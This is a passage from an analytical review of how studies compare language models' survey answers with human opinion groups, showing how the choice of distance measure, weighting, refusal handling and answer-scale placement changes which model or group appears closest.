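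The best of the 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. The best base model, OLMo-2 32B, scored 15.9, and the base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored 1.2. Ten models scored below 0. Seven of them were post-trained, and none had more than 13 billion parameters. These models are now old, and the low scores of the small ones are weak evidence about current leading models.

The score compares the model's error with the uniform answer's error. It doesn't measure how far the model is from uniform, so a model with sharply peaked answers and an almost uniform one can have the same score. The top score therefore doesn't support Hu and colleagues' interpretation that the best model's answers are still closer to uniform than to people's.

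They also compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions, sorting the questions by the normalized entropy of the human answers. Where people mostly agreed, the post-trained versions scored up to 40 points higher. This advantage shrank as people disagreed more, and above an entropy of about 0.8 the post-trained versions scored lower than the base models. The non-religious group's answers about crime, with an entropy of 0.78, would be close to that threshold.

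Base models were more accurate on questions where human answers had higher entropy, while post-trained models became less accurate as entropy rose. A near-uniform model would produce the first pattern even if it had no information about people, and an overly sharp model would produce the second.

However, the comparison also changes the measurement method, because the post-trained models stated percentages and the base models did not. When Hu and colleagues instead read the token probabilities of several post-trained models, every one scored lower, and many fell far below 0. Post-training would therefore probably have looked more harmful if the same method had been used for both kinds of model. In a statistical breakdown, the researchers estimated that post-training lowered scores by 1.7 points by making answers less spread out and raised them by 6.5 points in other ways, probably by making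 the models better at following instructions.

*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* shows how large the errors can be when researchers use token probabilities with post-trained models. It gave five open models 100 OpinionQA questions and asked them to answer as members of eight groups, such as Hispanic women or Asian men. Random answers had an average Wasserstein distance of 0.25 from people's answers, and Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B did worse. The best model was one of the smallest, OLMo-2 7B, at 0.13.

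Llama put more than 99.9 percent of its probability on a single option in 88 percent of cases. It was still good at identifying the majority's answer, so a score worse than random doesn't mean it had no information about the groups. The researchers did not vary the order of the options, so it is unclear how much of this concentration came from a preference for certain letters or positions.

The models' answers were closest to people's when they answered as Black respondents and furthest when they answered as White respondents. This could reflect what the models learned about each group or how evenly each group spreads its answers. The single random baseline of 0.25 can't separate the two explanations, because the distance between random answers and people's answers is different for each group.

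### What about the models of late 2026?

Some of the newest models still give answers that are far too concentrated on one option. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) asked six models to choose between two positions on each of eight Korean policy questions, with the positions in random order and without letter labels. The main model was OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, and the others included Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1. The table shows the share choosing the first position for GPT-6-sol without a persona, for GPT-6-sol playing 640 detailed Korean personas, and for respondents in the human surveys.

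| Question | No persona | 640 personas | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment before growth | 100% | 90% | 68% |
| Penalties before voluntary efforts | 18% | 43% | 54% |
| Adapting to climate change before energy transition | 1% | 97% | 70% |
| Renewables before recycling technology | 100% | 12% | 51% |
| Flexible work before higher leave benefits | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| More childcare support before a better curriculum | 100% | 79% | 58% |
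| Tax benefits before cash support | 0% | 11% | 56% |
| Easier housing loans before reserved housing | 49% | 98% | 53% |

With personas, the six models' answers differed from the human shares by an average of 23 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. Answering 50–50 to every question would have given an average difference of about 9 points, so all six did much worse than uniform. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because people had ranked their choices from longer lists, which the researchers then reduced to two positions. But GPT-6-sol was still 31 points away when it received the original lists.

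The 49 percent on housing may be an average of answers that each strongly favored one position, rather than a sign of a balanced view. Without a persona and with the temperature at zero, little changed between queries except the order of the two positions, so a model that always chose whichever position came first would also end up near 50 percent.

Personas made the models' answers more varied but did not make them accurate about groups. When one human group favored a position more than another, the researchers checked whether the matching personas differed in the same direction. GPT-6-sol's personas did in 49 of 110 comparisons and differed in the opposite direction in 51.

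*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) found that models' answers split too sharply along party lines. Party affiliation explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the models' answers as in real people's. GPT-6.1-Sol was the most extreme, but it answered all of a persona's questions in one query, which may have made its answers more consistent.

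Stated percentages still give better results. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 on 400 results for particular groups in recent opinion surveys. The models' answers had a total variation distance of only about 0.06 from the real ones. However, for 14 to 20 percent of the real group differences, the models gave exactly the national figure, so some of this accuracy probably comes from having the national result rather than from information about the group.

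Some errors persist when the elicitation method changes. In *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, personas with two traits, such as Black and Republican. In roughly four out of five cases, the errors resembled those for one trait alone more than the sum of the errors for both traits. When the researchers repeated the test on models from five families, the share was between 75 and 83 percent whether they used stated counts, repeated sampling or token probabilities.

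None of these studies of late-2026 models tests group matching, in which a model answers without a persona and researchers look for the closest group. Entropy is still a problem for group matching, but now often because the model's answers are too concentrated on one option rather than nearly uniform. This favors groups that agree with the model's single choice.

As a small illustration, the next table uses the Korean figures to compare GPT-6-sol's no-persona answers with those of four age groups on the four environmental questions (the first four in the previous table). Distances are average differences in percentage points, and bold marks the closest group.

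| Age group | Share putting the environment first | Distance from GPT-6-sol | Distance from a 50–50 answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19–29 | 51% | 51.5 | **7.3** |
| 30–44 | 58% | 49.5 | 9.8 |
| 45–59 | 75% | 45.0 | 12.3 |
| 60 and over | 81% | **42.8** | 13.5 |

GPT-6-sol is closest to the oldest of the four age groups, and a uniform answer is closest to the youngest. Ordering the groups by distance from GPT-6-sol gives exactly the reverse of ordering them by distance from a uniform answer. Almost all of GPT-6-sol's ranking comes from one question, on which it always put the environment first. The more members of a group do the same, the closer the group is to GPT-6-sol and the further it is from a uniform answer. On the other three questions, GPT-6-sol's average distances from the four groups are within 2 points of one another, so the ranking is no evidence that it shares the views of older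 Koreans.

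## How often do the measures disagree on real data?

Changing the similarity measure can change three results: whether a model does better than a content-free baseline such as a uniform answer, which of several models is closest to a population, and which group a single model matches best. Only the third directly concerns whom a model represents, and hardly anyone has tested whether it changes with the measure. Researchers have tested the first two more often, and the measures disagree more about whether a model beats the baseline than about which model is closest.

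### Does the model beat a uniform answer?

The base models that answered Pew's inequality questions beat a uniform answer in 20 of 21 comparisons by Wasserstein distance but in only 11 by total variation. *RADIUS* (Łajewska, Davidson and colleagues, 2026) found similar disagreements between measures in a study of simulated respondents. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, 1,000 personas from each of three sources: answers to social science surveys, reviews by film critics, and online shopping histories. Each persona answered independently, and the researchers compared the combined answers with people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, and to three of the Pew polls in OpinionQA.

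They also recorded how often the personas' most common answer was also people's most common answer, counting it as correct if it was statistically tied for first place. The table shows two of the four surveys. Smaller distances mean a closer match.

| Survey and source of answers | Top choice found | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey: social survey personas | 70% | 0.31 | 0.09 | **0.38** |
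| General Social Survey: film critic personas | 67% | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| General Social Survey: shopper personas | **77%** | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| General Social Survey: uniform answer | 10% | **0.25** | **0.05** | 0.39 |
| Food and health: social survey personas | 74% | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| Food and health: film critic personas | 71% | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Food and health: shopper personas | **77%** | **0.33** | **0.11** | **0.42** |
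| Food and health: uniform answer | 32% | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.69 |

On the General Social Survey, a uniform distribution over the answer options is closer to people's answers than any set of personas by total variation (0.254 against 0.31 to 0.38) and by Jensen-Shannon divergence. By Wasserstein distance, the social survey personas are slightly closer than the uniform distribution. On the food and health poll, all three sets of personas are much closer than the uniform distribution by Wasserstein distance, but almost equally close by Jensen-Shannon divergence.

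The four surveys give 12 comparisons between a set of personas and a uniform answer. The personas beat the uniform answer in five comparisons by Wasserstein distance and in two by Jensen-Shannon divergence, and the two measures disagree in three of the 12. They agree on the surveys about family and relationships and about political views. The uniform answer beats every set of personas on family and relationships, and only the social survey personas beat it on political views.

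The 10 percent for finding the top choice makes the uniform answer look worse than it should. A uniform answer gives every option the same share, so it has no top choice and its score depends on how the software breaks ties. Random answers, which do have a top choice, matched people's top choice on 38 percent of the General Social Survey questions, and a bell-shaped baseline matched it on 45 percent. The personas did clearly better than both, at 67 to 77 percent, so they carry information about what most people think, even where a uniform answer is closer to the full distribution.

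### Where does the disagreement come from?

One Pew question asks people how satisfied they are with their social life. These are the answers of 9,834 people and of the social survey personas, calculated from the counts that Łajewska and colleagues published.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30.6% | 46.7% | 18.0% | 4.5% | 0.2% |
| Personas | 0.1% | 92.0% | 2.2% | 0% | 5.7% |

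The personas' most common answer was the same as people's, but its lead over the other options was much too large. About half of the personas' answers would have to change to match people's, though most of those would move only one step, from option 2 to option 1 or 3. If the answers were instead spread evenly across the options, fewer would have to change, but they would have to move further.

Treating a refusal as a fifth step on the scale, after option 4, reproduces the published Wasserstein distance of 0.52 for this question. The next table compares the personas with a uniform answer, first with refusals treated this way and then with refusals removed.

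| Measure | Personas | Uniform | Personas, no refusals | Uniform, no refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.51 | **0.37** | 0.51 | **0.27** |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.21 | **0.12** | 0.20 | **0.06** |
| Wasserstein | **0.52** | 1.03 | 0.55 | **0.54** |

When the scale includes refusals, the personas are twice as close as the uniform answer by Wasserstein distance but further away by the other two measures. When refusals are excluded, the uniform answer is closer by all three measures, though only slightly by Wasserstein distance. Wasserstein distance reverses the ranking on this question because the uniform answer puts a fifth of its weight on refusal, which almost nobody chose and which is placed at the far end of the scale.

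The same thing may explain part of the large Wasserstein gap on the food and health poll, since OpinionQA questions include a refusal option. The General Social Survey examples in the paper don't, and on that survey the uniform answer does about as well as the best personas by Wasserstein distance.

In a second example, the model gets the majority wrong, but its Jensen-Shannon divergence from the human answers looks negligible. Asked whether they regularly limit the sugar they eat, 1,455 people (57 percent) chose the first answer and 1,082 (43 percent) chose the second. The shopper personas split 34 to 66. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is only 0.03, while the total variation is 0.23.

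The divergence looks so small mainly because it is the square of the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0.17. But no distance of this kind gives special weight to the majority answer. If all 1,000 personas had chosen the first answer, they would have matched people's top choice but been further from people's answers on both measures, at 0.43 and 0.18. Someone who wants to predict which side wins a vote needs to check the top choice separately.

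### Do the measures rank models the same way?

Total variation, Jensen-Shannon divergence and Wasserstein distance rank the three persona sources in the same order in all four surveys. This is probably because all three sets of answers come from one model and err in a similar way, by putting too much weight on one option. A uniform answer spreads weight too evenly, so its rank depends on which error the measure penalizes more.

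On the General Social Survey, the shopper personas matched the top choice most often, but the social survey personas were closest by all three distances. The 7-point difference between them in matching the top choice was not statistically significant.

*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* found that the ranking of models differed markedly between Jensen-Shannon divergence and chi-square divergence. Its researchers asked six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini Flash, to reproduce the answers of 20 practitioners who handle alarms in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organization's networks for attacks. The models looked close to the practitioners by Jensen-Shannon divergence, but most looked far away by chi-square divergence.

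Chi-square divergence squares the difference on each option and divides it by the human share:

chi-square = sum over options of (model share − human share)² / human share

Dividing by the human share makes rare answers count heavily. If one practitioner in 20 chose an option and the model gives it 20 percent, that option alone adds 0.15² / 0.05 = 0.45. If nobody chose it, the result is infinite, and with only 20 people, some options will often go unchosen. The researchers attribute the models' poor results to too much weight on rare options.

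The change in ranking is better evidence of disagreement than the contrast between "close" and "far", because the study used different formulas to turn the two measures into scores. It used 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence for one and 1/(1 + chi-square) for the other. On these scales, a uniform model would score 0.90 and 0.36 against the polarized group from the earlier example (45, 5, 5 and 45 percent), and 0.96 and 0.73 against the leaning group (40, 35, 15 and 10 percent). Both measures rank the leaning group first, but a reader who saw only the polarized group's scores would think the measures contradicted each other.

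Libovický (2026) made a broader comparison in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, putting 143 World Values Survey questions to four small post-trained models (LLaMA 3, Mistral, EuroLLM and Qwen 2.5) in English, German and Czech. The models gave either just a number or their reasoning followed by a number. Libovický collected the answers both by taking the single most likely reply and by sampling repeatedly, then compared them with people's answers in six countries.

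One measure was the squared difference between the model's answers and a country's average answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. It does not reflect how divided the country is. The other was KL divergence between the distributions, which compares the share of answers for each option.

Across all comparisons, the linear correlation between the two measures was only 0.465, with 0.276 for LLaMA 3 and 0.832 for Mistral. It matters more here whether the measures put the comparisons in the same order. The rank correlation was higher, at 0.717 overall, 0.389 for LLaMA 3 and 0.925 for Mistral. So the measures usually agree on the order for Mistral but often disagree for LLaMA 3.

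The choice of measure can also affect which method a researcher uses to get answers from a model. When LLaMA 3 gave only numbers, sampling its replies instead of taking the single most likely one brought its answers closer to Americans' by squared difference, from 0.098 to 0.073, but moved them further away by KL divergence, from 1.71 to 2.99.

### Can a close match on every question still be wrong?

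All the measures so far compare one question at a time, but people's answers to different questions are related. Someone who wants religion to have a larger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. A model could match the share of people who hold each view and still combine the views in ways that people don't.

To test for this, Libovický calculated the correlation between every pair of questions, across respondents for each country and across repeated runs for each model. The self-correlation distance is the overall difference between a country's table of correlations and a model's.

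Libovický got the best average match with Americans by having Mistral reason first and sampling its answers. Mistral's squared difference from Americans was 0.022 and its KL divergence was 0.26, about as close as some Western countries are to one another. But its self-correlation distance was 1.62, while the distances between countries ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. Its answers were too strongly correlated with one another, with an overall correlation strength of 2.80 compared with 1.66 for Americans.

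LLaMA 3 in the same set-up had a much worse average match, with a squared difference of 0.059 and a KL divergence of 1.47. Yet its self-correlation distance was smaller, at 1.29, and its correlation strength was close to the human value, at 1.70. Which model better represents Americans therefore depends on whether the researcher cares about individual answers or about how those answers correlate.

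Some of the excess consistency may come from having each model answer the whole questionnaire in one conversation, since its earlier answers remained in the prompt and could have influenced later ones. People also answer in one sitting, but they don't have a transcript of their earlier answers.

Training a model to match answer distributions doesn't necessarily fix its mistakes about which answer is most common. Łajewska and colleagues repeated an experiment by Cao and colleagues, who had trained models on World Values Survey answers. Training cut a small open model's average total variation distance from 0.50 to 0.26 and raised how often it identified the most common answer from 37 to 54 percent. But on 45.9 percent of the questions where the distance fell, the trained model still put the wrong answer first.

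While repeating the experiment, they also found that the released code for Wasserstein distance did not measure how far the shares would have to move along the options to match. It treated the shares as the values to compare, in effect sorting each list by size and averaging the gaps, regardless of which option each share belonged to. A model with shares of 70, 20, 7 and 3 percent would be at distance zero from a group with shares of 3, 7, 20 and 70 percent. The code therefore measures only whether the model and the group concentrate their answers to a similar degree, not whether they hold similar views.

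### Does the closest group change?

Researchers can test whether the closest group depends on the measure by comparing the same model answers with several groups, using the same questions and at least two measures. The persona and security studies each compared models with one population at a time. Libovický compared every set-up with six countries using two measures, but only to study the measures, not to claim that a model represents a particular country.

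The table shows two of the clear reversals in the published results, with the closest country in bold. Qwen gave only numbers, while Mistral reasoned first. Both sets of answers come from repeated sampling.

| Country | Qwen in English, squared difference | Qwen in English, KL | Mistral in Czech, squared difference | Mistral in Czech, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.074 | 1.27 | 0.039 | 0.47 |
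| United Kingdom | 0.075 | 1.17 | 0.045 | 0.45 |
| Czechia | 0.080 | 1.48 | **0.036** | 0.46 |
| Germany | 0.081 | **1.15** | 0.056 | 0.46 |
| Iran | 0.076 | 1.35 | 0.052 | **0.41** |
| China | **0.065** | 1.33 | 0.050 | 0.49 |

Qwen is closest to China and furthest from Germany by squared difference, but closest to Germany by KL divergence. Either result would be easy to explain, as the influence of Qwen's Chinese developers in the first case or of Western text in the second. When Mistral answers in Czech, it is closest to Czechs by squared difference but to Iranians by KL divergence.

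Reversals this large are uncommon. In six of the eight combinations of model and prompt that used English and sampling, the two measures give the same closest country or a tie. For LLaMA 3 with reasoning, the closest country switches between the United Kingdom and Germany, but their KL values differ by only 0.01. Only Qwen shows a clear reversal. Many of the gaps between countries are also small enough to be affected by chance, since Libovický found that squared differences need about 100 samples to settle within 0.005 and that KL divergence needs several hundred.

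Reversals also occur when no model is involved. Libovický calculated the KL divergence between the countries themselves in both directions. In one direction, Germany is closest to the United Kingdom, at 0.09, and the United States is at 0.15. In the other, the United States is closest, at 0.07, and Germany is at 0.08. Czechia's closest country also changes, from the United Kingdom to the United States. For the other four countries, the closest country stays the same. These figures come from more than a thousand respondents per country, so the small number of model samples can't be the cause.

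Two other studies use more than one measure on different groups, but neither can establish how often the measures disagree. *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with Pew surveys on religion and society from 12 Asian countries and territories. For three of the models, it lists both the OpinionQA score, which is based on Wasserstein distance, and Jensen-Shannon divergence.

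| Model and place | OpinionQA score (higher is closer) | Jensen-Shannon, English prompt (lower is closer) | Jensen-Shannon, local language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, Sri Lanka | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2, Taiwan | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Mistral 7B, South Korea | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

Taiwan ranks second by the OpinionQA score and last by Jensen-Shannon, swapping ranks with South Korea. But each place has a different model, so it is impossible to tell whether a difference comes from the populations or the models.

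The two columns for Taiwan probably describe different questions. A Jensen-Shannon value of 0.81 means that at least 66 percent of the model's answers would have to change, each by at least one step, to match people's. On questions with up to five options, this would limit the OpinionQA score to about 0.84, well below the reported 0.95. The researchers' discussion suggests that the high scores come from questions that don't mention religion and the high divergences from questions that do.

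The results on religion also depend on the measure. On the Wasserstein-based score, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 94.6 percent on other questions to 89.9 percent on religious ones, and GPT-4o-mini fell from 95.2 to 90.2 percent. These drops support the paper's conclusion that models represent religious views poorly. But by Jensen-Shannon divergence, Gemini was slightly closer to people on religious questions than on others, by 0.018, and GPT-4o-mini was practically unchanged. The evidence that these two models do worse on religion therefore comes mainly from the Wasserstein-based score.

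*Reward Model Perspectives* tested seven reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. On OpinionQA, the groups they matched best included people with incomes under $30,000, people in the American South and people with less formal education. The rankings were broadly similar across the seven models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 across all groups. The correlation was highest for income (0.91) and close to zero for US citizenship (0.05).

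That correlation describes agreement between models, not between measures. The study used only Wasserstein distance on OpinionQA and only Jensen-Shannon distance on PRISM, a collection of people's conversations with language models. Because the measure and the dataset changed together, the results can't show whether changing just one of them would change the closest group. Computing both distances on OpinionQA would have isolated the effect of the measure without requiring new responses from the models.

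The agreement about income also isn't strong evidence that the seven models learned poorer people's views, since near-uniform answer distributions would favor the same groups.

### What does a blended measure hide?

Researchers can average two measures that disagree, as Merzlyakova and colleagues did with Wasserstein and Jensen-Shannon distance. They weighted the two equally, but when models answered in free text, Jensen-Shannon distance made up about two thirds of the combined score. A 10 percent improvement in Jensen-Shannon distance therefore changed the score about twice as much as a 10 percent improvement in Wasserstein distance.

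The question about people's social lives shows what can be lost. The next table gives the average of the two distances, counting a refusal to answer as the last step on the scale.

| | Wasserstein, scaled | Jensen-Shannon distance, scaled | Equal blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personas | **0.13** | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Uniform answer | 0.26 | **0.42** | 0.34 |

The personas and the uniform answer appear equally good on the blended score, although the personas identify the most common answer and exaggerate its share, while the uniform answer contains no information about which answers are common. The blended score hides both the disagreement between the measures and the reason for it. Merzlyakova and colleagues leave refusals out of the Wasserstein part, and under that rule the uniform answer would win by 0.30 to 0.37. The tie therefore depends on a decision about refusals that readers can't see in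 the final score.

Merzlyakova and colleagues avoided most of this problem by also reporting the two distances separately. That let them see, for example, that asking models to explain their reasoning improved Jensen-Shannon distance more than Wasserstein distance. Their most striking reversal came from changing the answer format, not the measure. Mistral matched people best of three models when it chose from a list or answered freely, and worst when it rated its agreement with each option.

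*Beyond Marginal Distributions* chooses the measure by type of question but still averages the results into a single score, so a model that does well on ordinal questions and badly on nominal ones can get the same score as a model that does the opposite.

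## How do averaging and scoring choices change the winning group?

Comparing one model with 60 groups on the 1,498 OpinionQA questions produces almost 90,000 distances. To identify the closest group, researchers have to decide how much each question counts, whether to compare whole distributions or only average answers, what to do with refusals, and how many respondents a group needs. Any of these decisions can change which group is closest, even if the similarity measure stays the same.

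### How much should each question count?

Suppose a survey has 80 questions about the economy and 20 about religion. Group A's average distance from a model is 0.15 on the economic questions and 0.30 on the religious ones. Group B's is 0.20 on both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over questions | **0.18** | 0.20 |
| Average over topics | 0.225 | **0.20** |

Group A is closer to the model if every question counts equally, but Group B is closer if every topic counts equally. The closer group changes when religion makes up a third of the total weight. Neither average is wrong, but the number of questions on a topic usually depends on what the pollster set out to study that year, not on how much the topic matters to people.

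OpinionQA is more lopsided than this example. It has 73 questions about guns and 4 about abortion, because one of its 15 polls was about guns. News, social media and privacy together have 198 questions, and religion has 12. Religion therefore gets less than 1 percent of the weight in an average over questions and more than 4 percent in an average over the dataset's 23 broad topics. Pew also asks some questions as lists, such as how strongly money, exercise and other things affect a person's happiness. The dataset treats every item as a separate question, so a long list counts many times. Averaging over topics reduces this problem, but a question that belongs to several topics then counts more than once.

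Santurkar and colleagues weighted questions equally in their representativeness scores. Their consistency score is the share of topics on which a model's overall winning group also wins, and they chose that overall winner by weighting topics equally. A model's overall winner could therefore differ between the two scores.

The consistency scores, which run from 0.39 to 0.62, are averages over traits such as income and religion. Picking the closest group at random on each topic would give roughly 0.24, given the number of groups within each trait. The winners are more stable than that, but even the most consistent model has a different winner on nearly four in ten topics. The three highest scores belong to base models: ada, with 0.622, and AI21's j1-grande and j1-jumbo, with 0.612 each. Their stability could arise without learned opinions, because a model that spreads its answers almost evenly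 across the options would keep the same winner on every topic where the same group spread its answers most evenly.

Researchers also have to decide how much weight to give each respondent. Wightman and colleagues pooled respondents from 29 European countries and Israel without weighting countries by population, so that the largest would not dominate. Their results for low-income respondents therefore depend on how many people the survey reached in each country. Czolgowski and Iyasele averaged over personas, so a persona based on 15 respondents counts as much as one based on 350.

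### Can a model favor a different group on every topic?

In *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?* (2025), Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues found that models were strongly biased on each topic, but that the bias varied randomly between topics. They called this pattern machine bias. It differs from the usual claim that models favor one kind of person, such as educated liberals, on every topic.

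da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, reran the analysis from the original data. The study divided World Values Survey respondents into 687 groups by country, survey wave, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. It gave the models a persona for each group and asked about happiness, political position, religious attendance and trust in other people. The models barely changed their answers from one persona to another. On happiness, the median distance between two groups was 0.115 for people but only 0.033 for the open model Mixtral-8x7B, using Wasserstein distance scaled to a maximum of 1.

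When a model gives nearly the same answer for everyone, its error for a group is mostly the distance between that group and the model's usual answer. In the original study, this distance explained up to 93 to 95 percent of the variation in error. It mattered more than the groups' demographic traits in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question.

Differences in group entropy could produce some of this pattern. Suppose 50 percent of Group A and 20 percent of Group B say that most people can be trusted, and the rest of each group says that one has to be careful. On a happiness question with four answers, from "very happy" to "not at all happy", Group A splits 15, 75, 8 and 2 percent, and Group B splits 25, 45, 20 and 10 percent. The table shows total variation distances for two models that ignore their personas.

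| Model's answer | Trust, to A | Trust, to B | Happiness, to A | Happiness, to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | **0** | 0.30 | 0.50 | **0.20** |
| Always the second option | 0.50 | **0.20** | **0.25** | 0.55 |

On each topic, the uniform model is closer to the group with more even answers, which is Group A on trust and Group B on happiness. Wasserstein distance gives the same winners. So differences in entropy can change which group is favored from one topic to another, even if the model has no information about either group.

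But entropy can't explain why the favored group also differs between models, because all near-uniform models would favor the same group on the same topic. The second model in the table favors the opposite groups because it concentrates its answers on one option. Machine bias therefore requires only that each model has a usual answer that hardly depends on the persona, and that these usual answers differ between models. Researchers could separate the two explanations by checking whether a group's distance from a uniform distribution predicts a model's error as accurately as the group's distance from the model's usual answer does.

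Newer models have a similar problem. da Silva and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and six open models, including Gemma-4-31B. They tested the open models with and without extra training on German or Mexican survey answers. Including the two sets of Mixtral answers, they had 164 combinations of model version, question and elicitation method. In 157 of them, using the average survey answer as the prediction for every group was at least as accurate as using the model. The median correlation between which groups differed in the models' answers and which differed in reality was only 0.06.

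The total score combines three scores: accuracy, how much the groups differ, and whether the right groups differ. It is their geometric mean, the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, so one very low score pulls down the total even when accuracy is high. With an ordinary average, the models' mean total would have been 0.451 instead of 0.243.

The choice between an ordinary average and a geometric mean can also change which model wins. A model with scores of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.05 has an ordinary average of 0.62 and a geometric mean of 0.34. A model with scores of 0.70, 0.50 and 0.40 has an ordinary average of 0.53 and a geometric mean of 0.52, so it loses on the first measure and wins on the second. The geometric mean is better for studying differences between groups, because high accuracy can't make up for assigning the differences to the wrong groups.

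### What disappears when researchers compare average answers?

Some studies reduce each distribution to its average before comparing a model with a group. On a four-point scale, a model that gives each answer equally often has an average of 2.5, and so does the polarized group from earlier, with shares of 45, 5, 5 and 45 percent. Comparing averages therefore gives a perfect match, although 40 percent of the model's answers would have to change to match the group's distribution.

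Another group, with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, has an average of 2.3. Its Wasserstein distance from the uniform model is 0.20, half the polarized group's 0.40. But the polarized group matches better on average answers, because its average equals the model's, while the other group's differs by 0.2. Comparing averages therefore removes the advantage of evenly spread groups and instead favors groups whose average is near the middle of the scale, however divided they are.

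The difference between two averages is never larger than the Wasserstein distance, because moving one answer by one step changes the average by at most one step divided by the number of answers. This gives a quick check on published results. Czolgowski and Iyasele used only one question, which asked about the importance of God on a ten-point scale. Google's Gemma3-12B had a smaller scaled Wasserstein distance from Chinese personas (0.199) than from American ones (0.293), and the Polish model Bielik-11B was also closest to China. They called this an artifact of distribution shape, because 52 percent of Chinese respondents answered 1 and a model with concentrated answers can partly match that peak.

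That can't fully explain Gemma's result. The paper describes Gemma as answering 7 for nearly every persona, but the Chinese average is 2.8. That 4.2-point difference alone would make the scaled distance about 0.47. Gemma's distance was 0.199, so its answers for Chinese personas must have been much lower, averaging below about 4.6. A narrow peak is also easier to match only if the model's own peak is nearby. The Chinese model Qwen3-4B mostly gave high answers, and its distance from Chinese personas was 0.436, the largest in the study.

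Average answers also underlie a comparison of 20 countries. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik and colleagues told ten models, five American and five Chinese, to answer as an average person from each country, in each of 20 languages. They used the Values Survey Module, a 24-question survey that measures six cultural dimensions, such as individualism. Each dimension's score comes from four questions:

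dimension score = weight 1 × (Q1 − Q2) + weight 2 × (Q3 − Q4) + constant

Because the formula subtracts answers from each other, a model that answers 1 to everything gets the same score as one that answers 5 to everything or one that chooses uniformly at random. In all three cases, both differences average zero, leaving only the constant. So the models' answers weren't necessarily moderate, even though their scores were near the middle for almost every dimension and country.

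By raw difference from the human scores, India was the best-matched country. The researchers recognized that this was incidental, since India's culture is close to the average of the 20 countries and the models put every country near the middle. They proposed a deviation ratio instead:

deviation ratio = (country's distance from the global average) / (model's distance from the country)

Both distances are averages over the six dimensions. If a model gave the global average for every country, its distance from each country would equal that country's distance from the global average. The ratio would then be 1 for every country, and India would lose its advantage.

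| Country | Ratio |
|---|---|
| United States | 1.99 |
| Germany | 1.13 |
| India | 1.02 |
| China | 0.87 |
| Portugal | 0.62 |
| Bangladesh | 0.59 |

The United States now ranks first. Its ratio of 1.99 means the models were about half as far from Americans as the global average was. For the 15 of 20 countries with ratios below 1, the global average would have been a better guess than the models' answers, so their order in the ranking shows only how much worse the models did.

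This interpretation depends on the printed formula, which uses the country's own distance from the global average. Elsewhere, the study describes that distance as the one between the model's output and the global average. Under that description, a model that always gave the global average would have a ratio of 0, so a ratio of 1 would no longer indicate an uninformative model.

### What happens to refusals and middle answers?

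OpinionQA scores leave out refusals, so they can omit a large mismatch between a model and people. Ada put 17 percent of its probability on refusing, about 15 percentage points more than people did. Text-davinci-003 refused 2 percent of the time, so leaving out refusals makes almost no difference to its score. Leaving them out therefore favors ada over text-davinci-003. It affects the ranking of groups only if some groups refuse more than others or if the people who refuse would have answered differently from the rest.

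Refusals can also remove whole questions from a comparison. In the study by Wightman and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 refused in 20.8 percent of cases, compared with 0.8 percent for Mistral Large. To compare the ten models fairly, the researchers dropped the eight questions that at least one model had not answered. Most of these concerned controversial topics or specific institutions, and four were among the questions that people most often left unanswered.

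Dropping the eight questions changed some of the models' ranks. On all the questions each model had answered, Mistral Medium 3.5 with high reasoning effort led GPT-5.2 by 0.614 to 0.609. On the shared questions, GPT-5.2 led by 0.591 to 0.584. Groups' ranks could change too, because a group that differs from the others mainly on controversial topics will look more like them once those topics are removed.

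Another scoring choice is where to place a middle answer. One Pew question asks whether men or women in top business positions are better at working out compromises. Pew lists "no difference" last, but OpinionQA moves it to the middle. Suppose a model always answers that women are better. In Group A, 25 percent say men, 5 percent say women and 70 percent see no difference. In Group B, the shares are 65, 25 and 10 percent.

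| Treatment of "no difference" | Wasserstein to A | Wasserstein to B |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway between the other answers | **0.60** | 0.70 |
| Third step, after "women" | 0.95 | **0.75** |
| Left out | 0.83 | **0.72** |

Group A is closer to the model only if "no difference" is placed in the middle of the scale. That is the most sensible place for it on this question, but it means that most of Group A counts as half agreeing with the model. Total variation distance, which ignores how far apart the answers are on the scale, also puts Group B closer.

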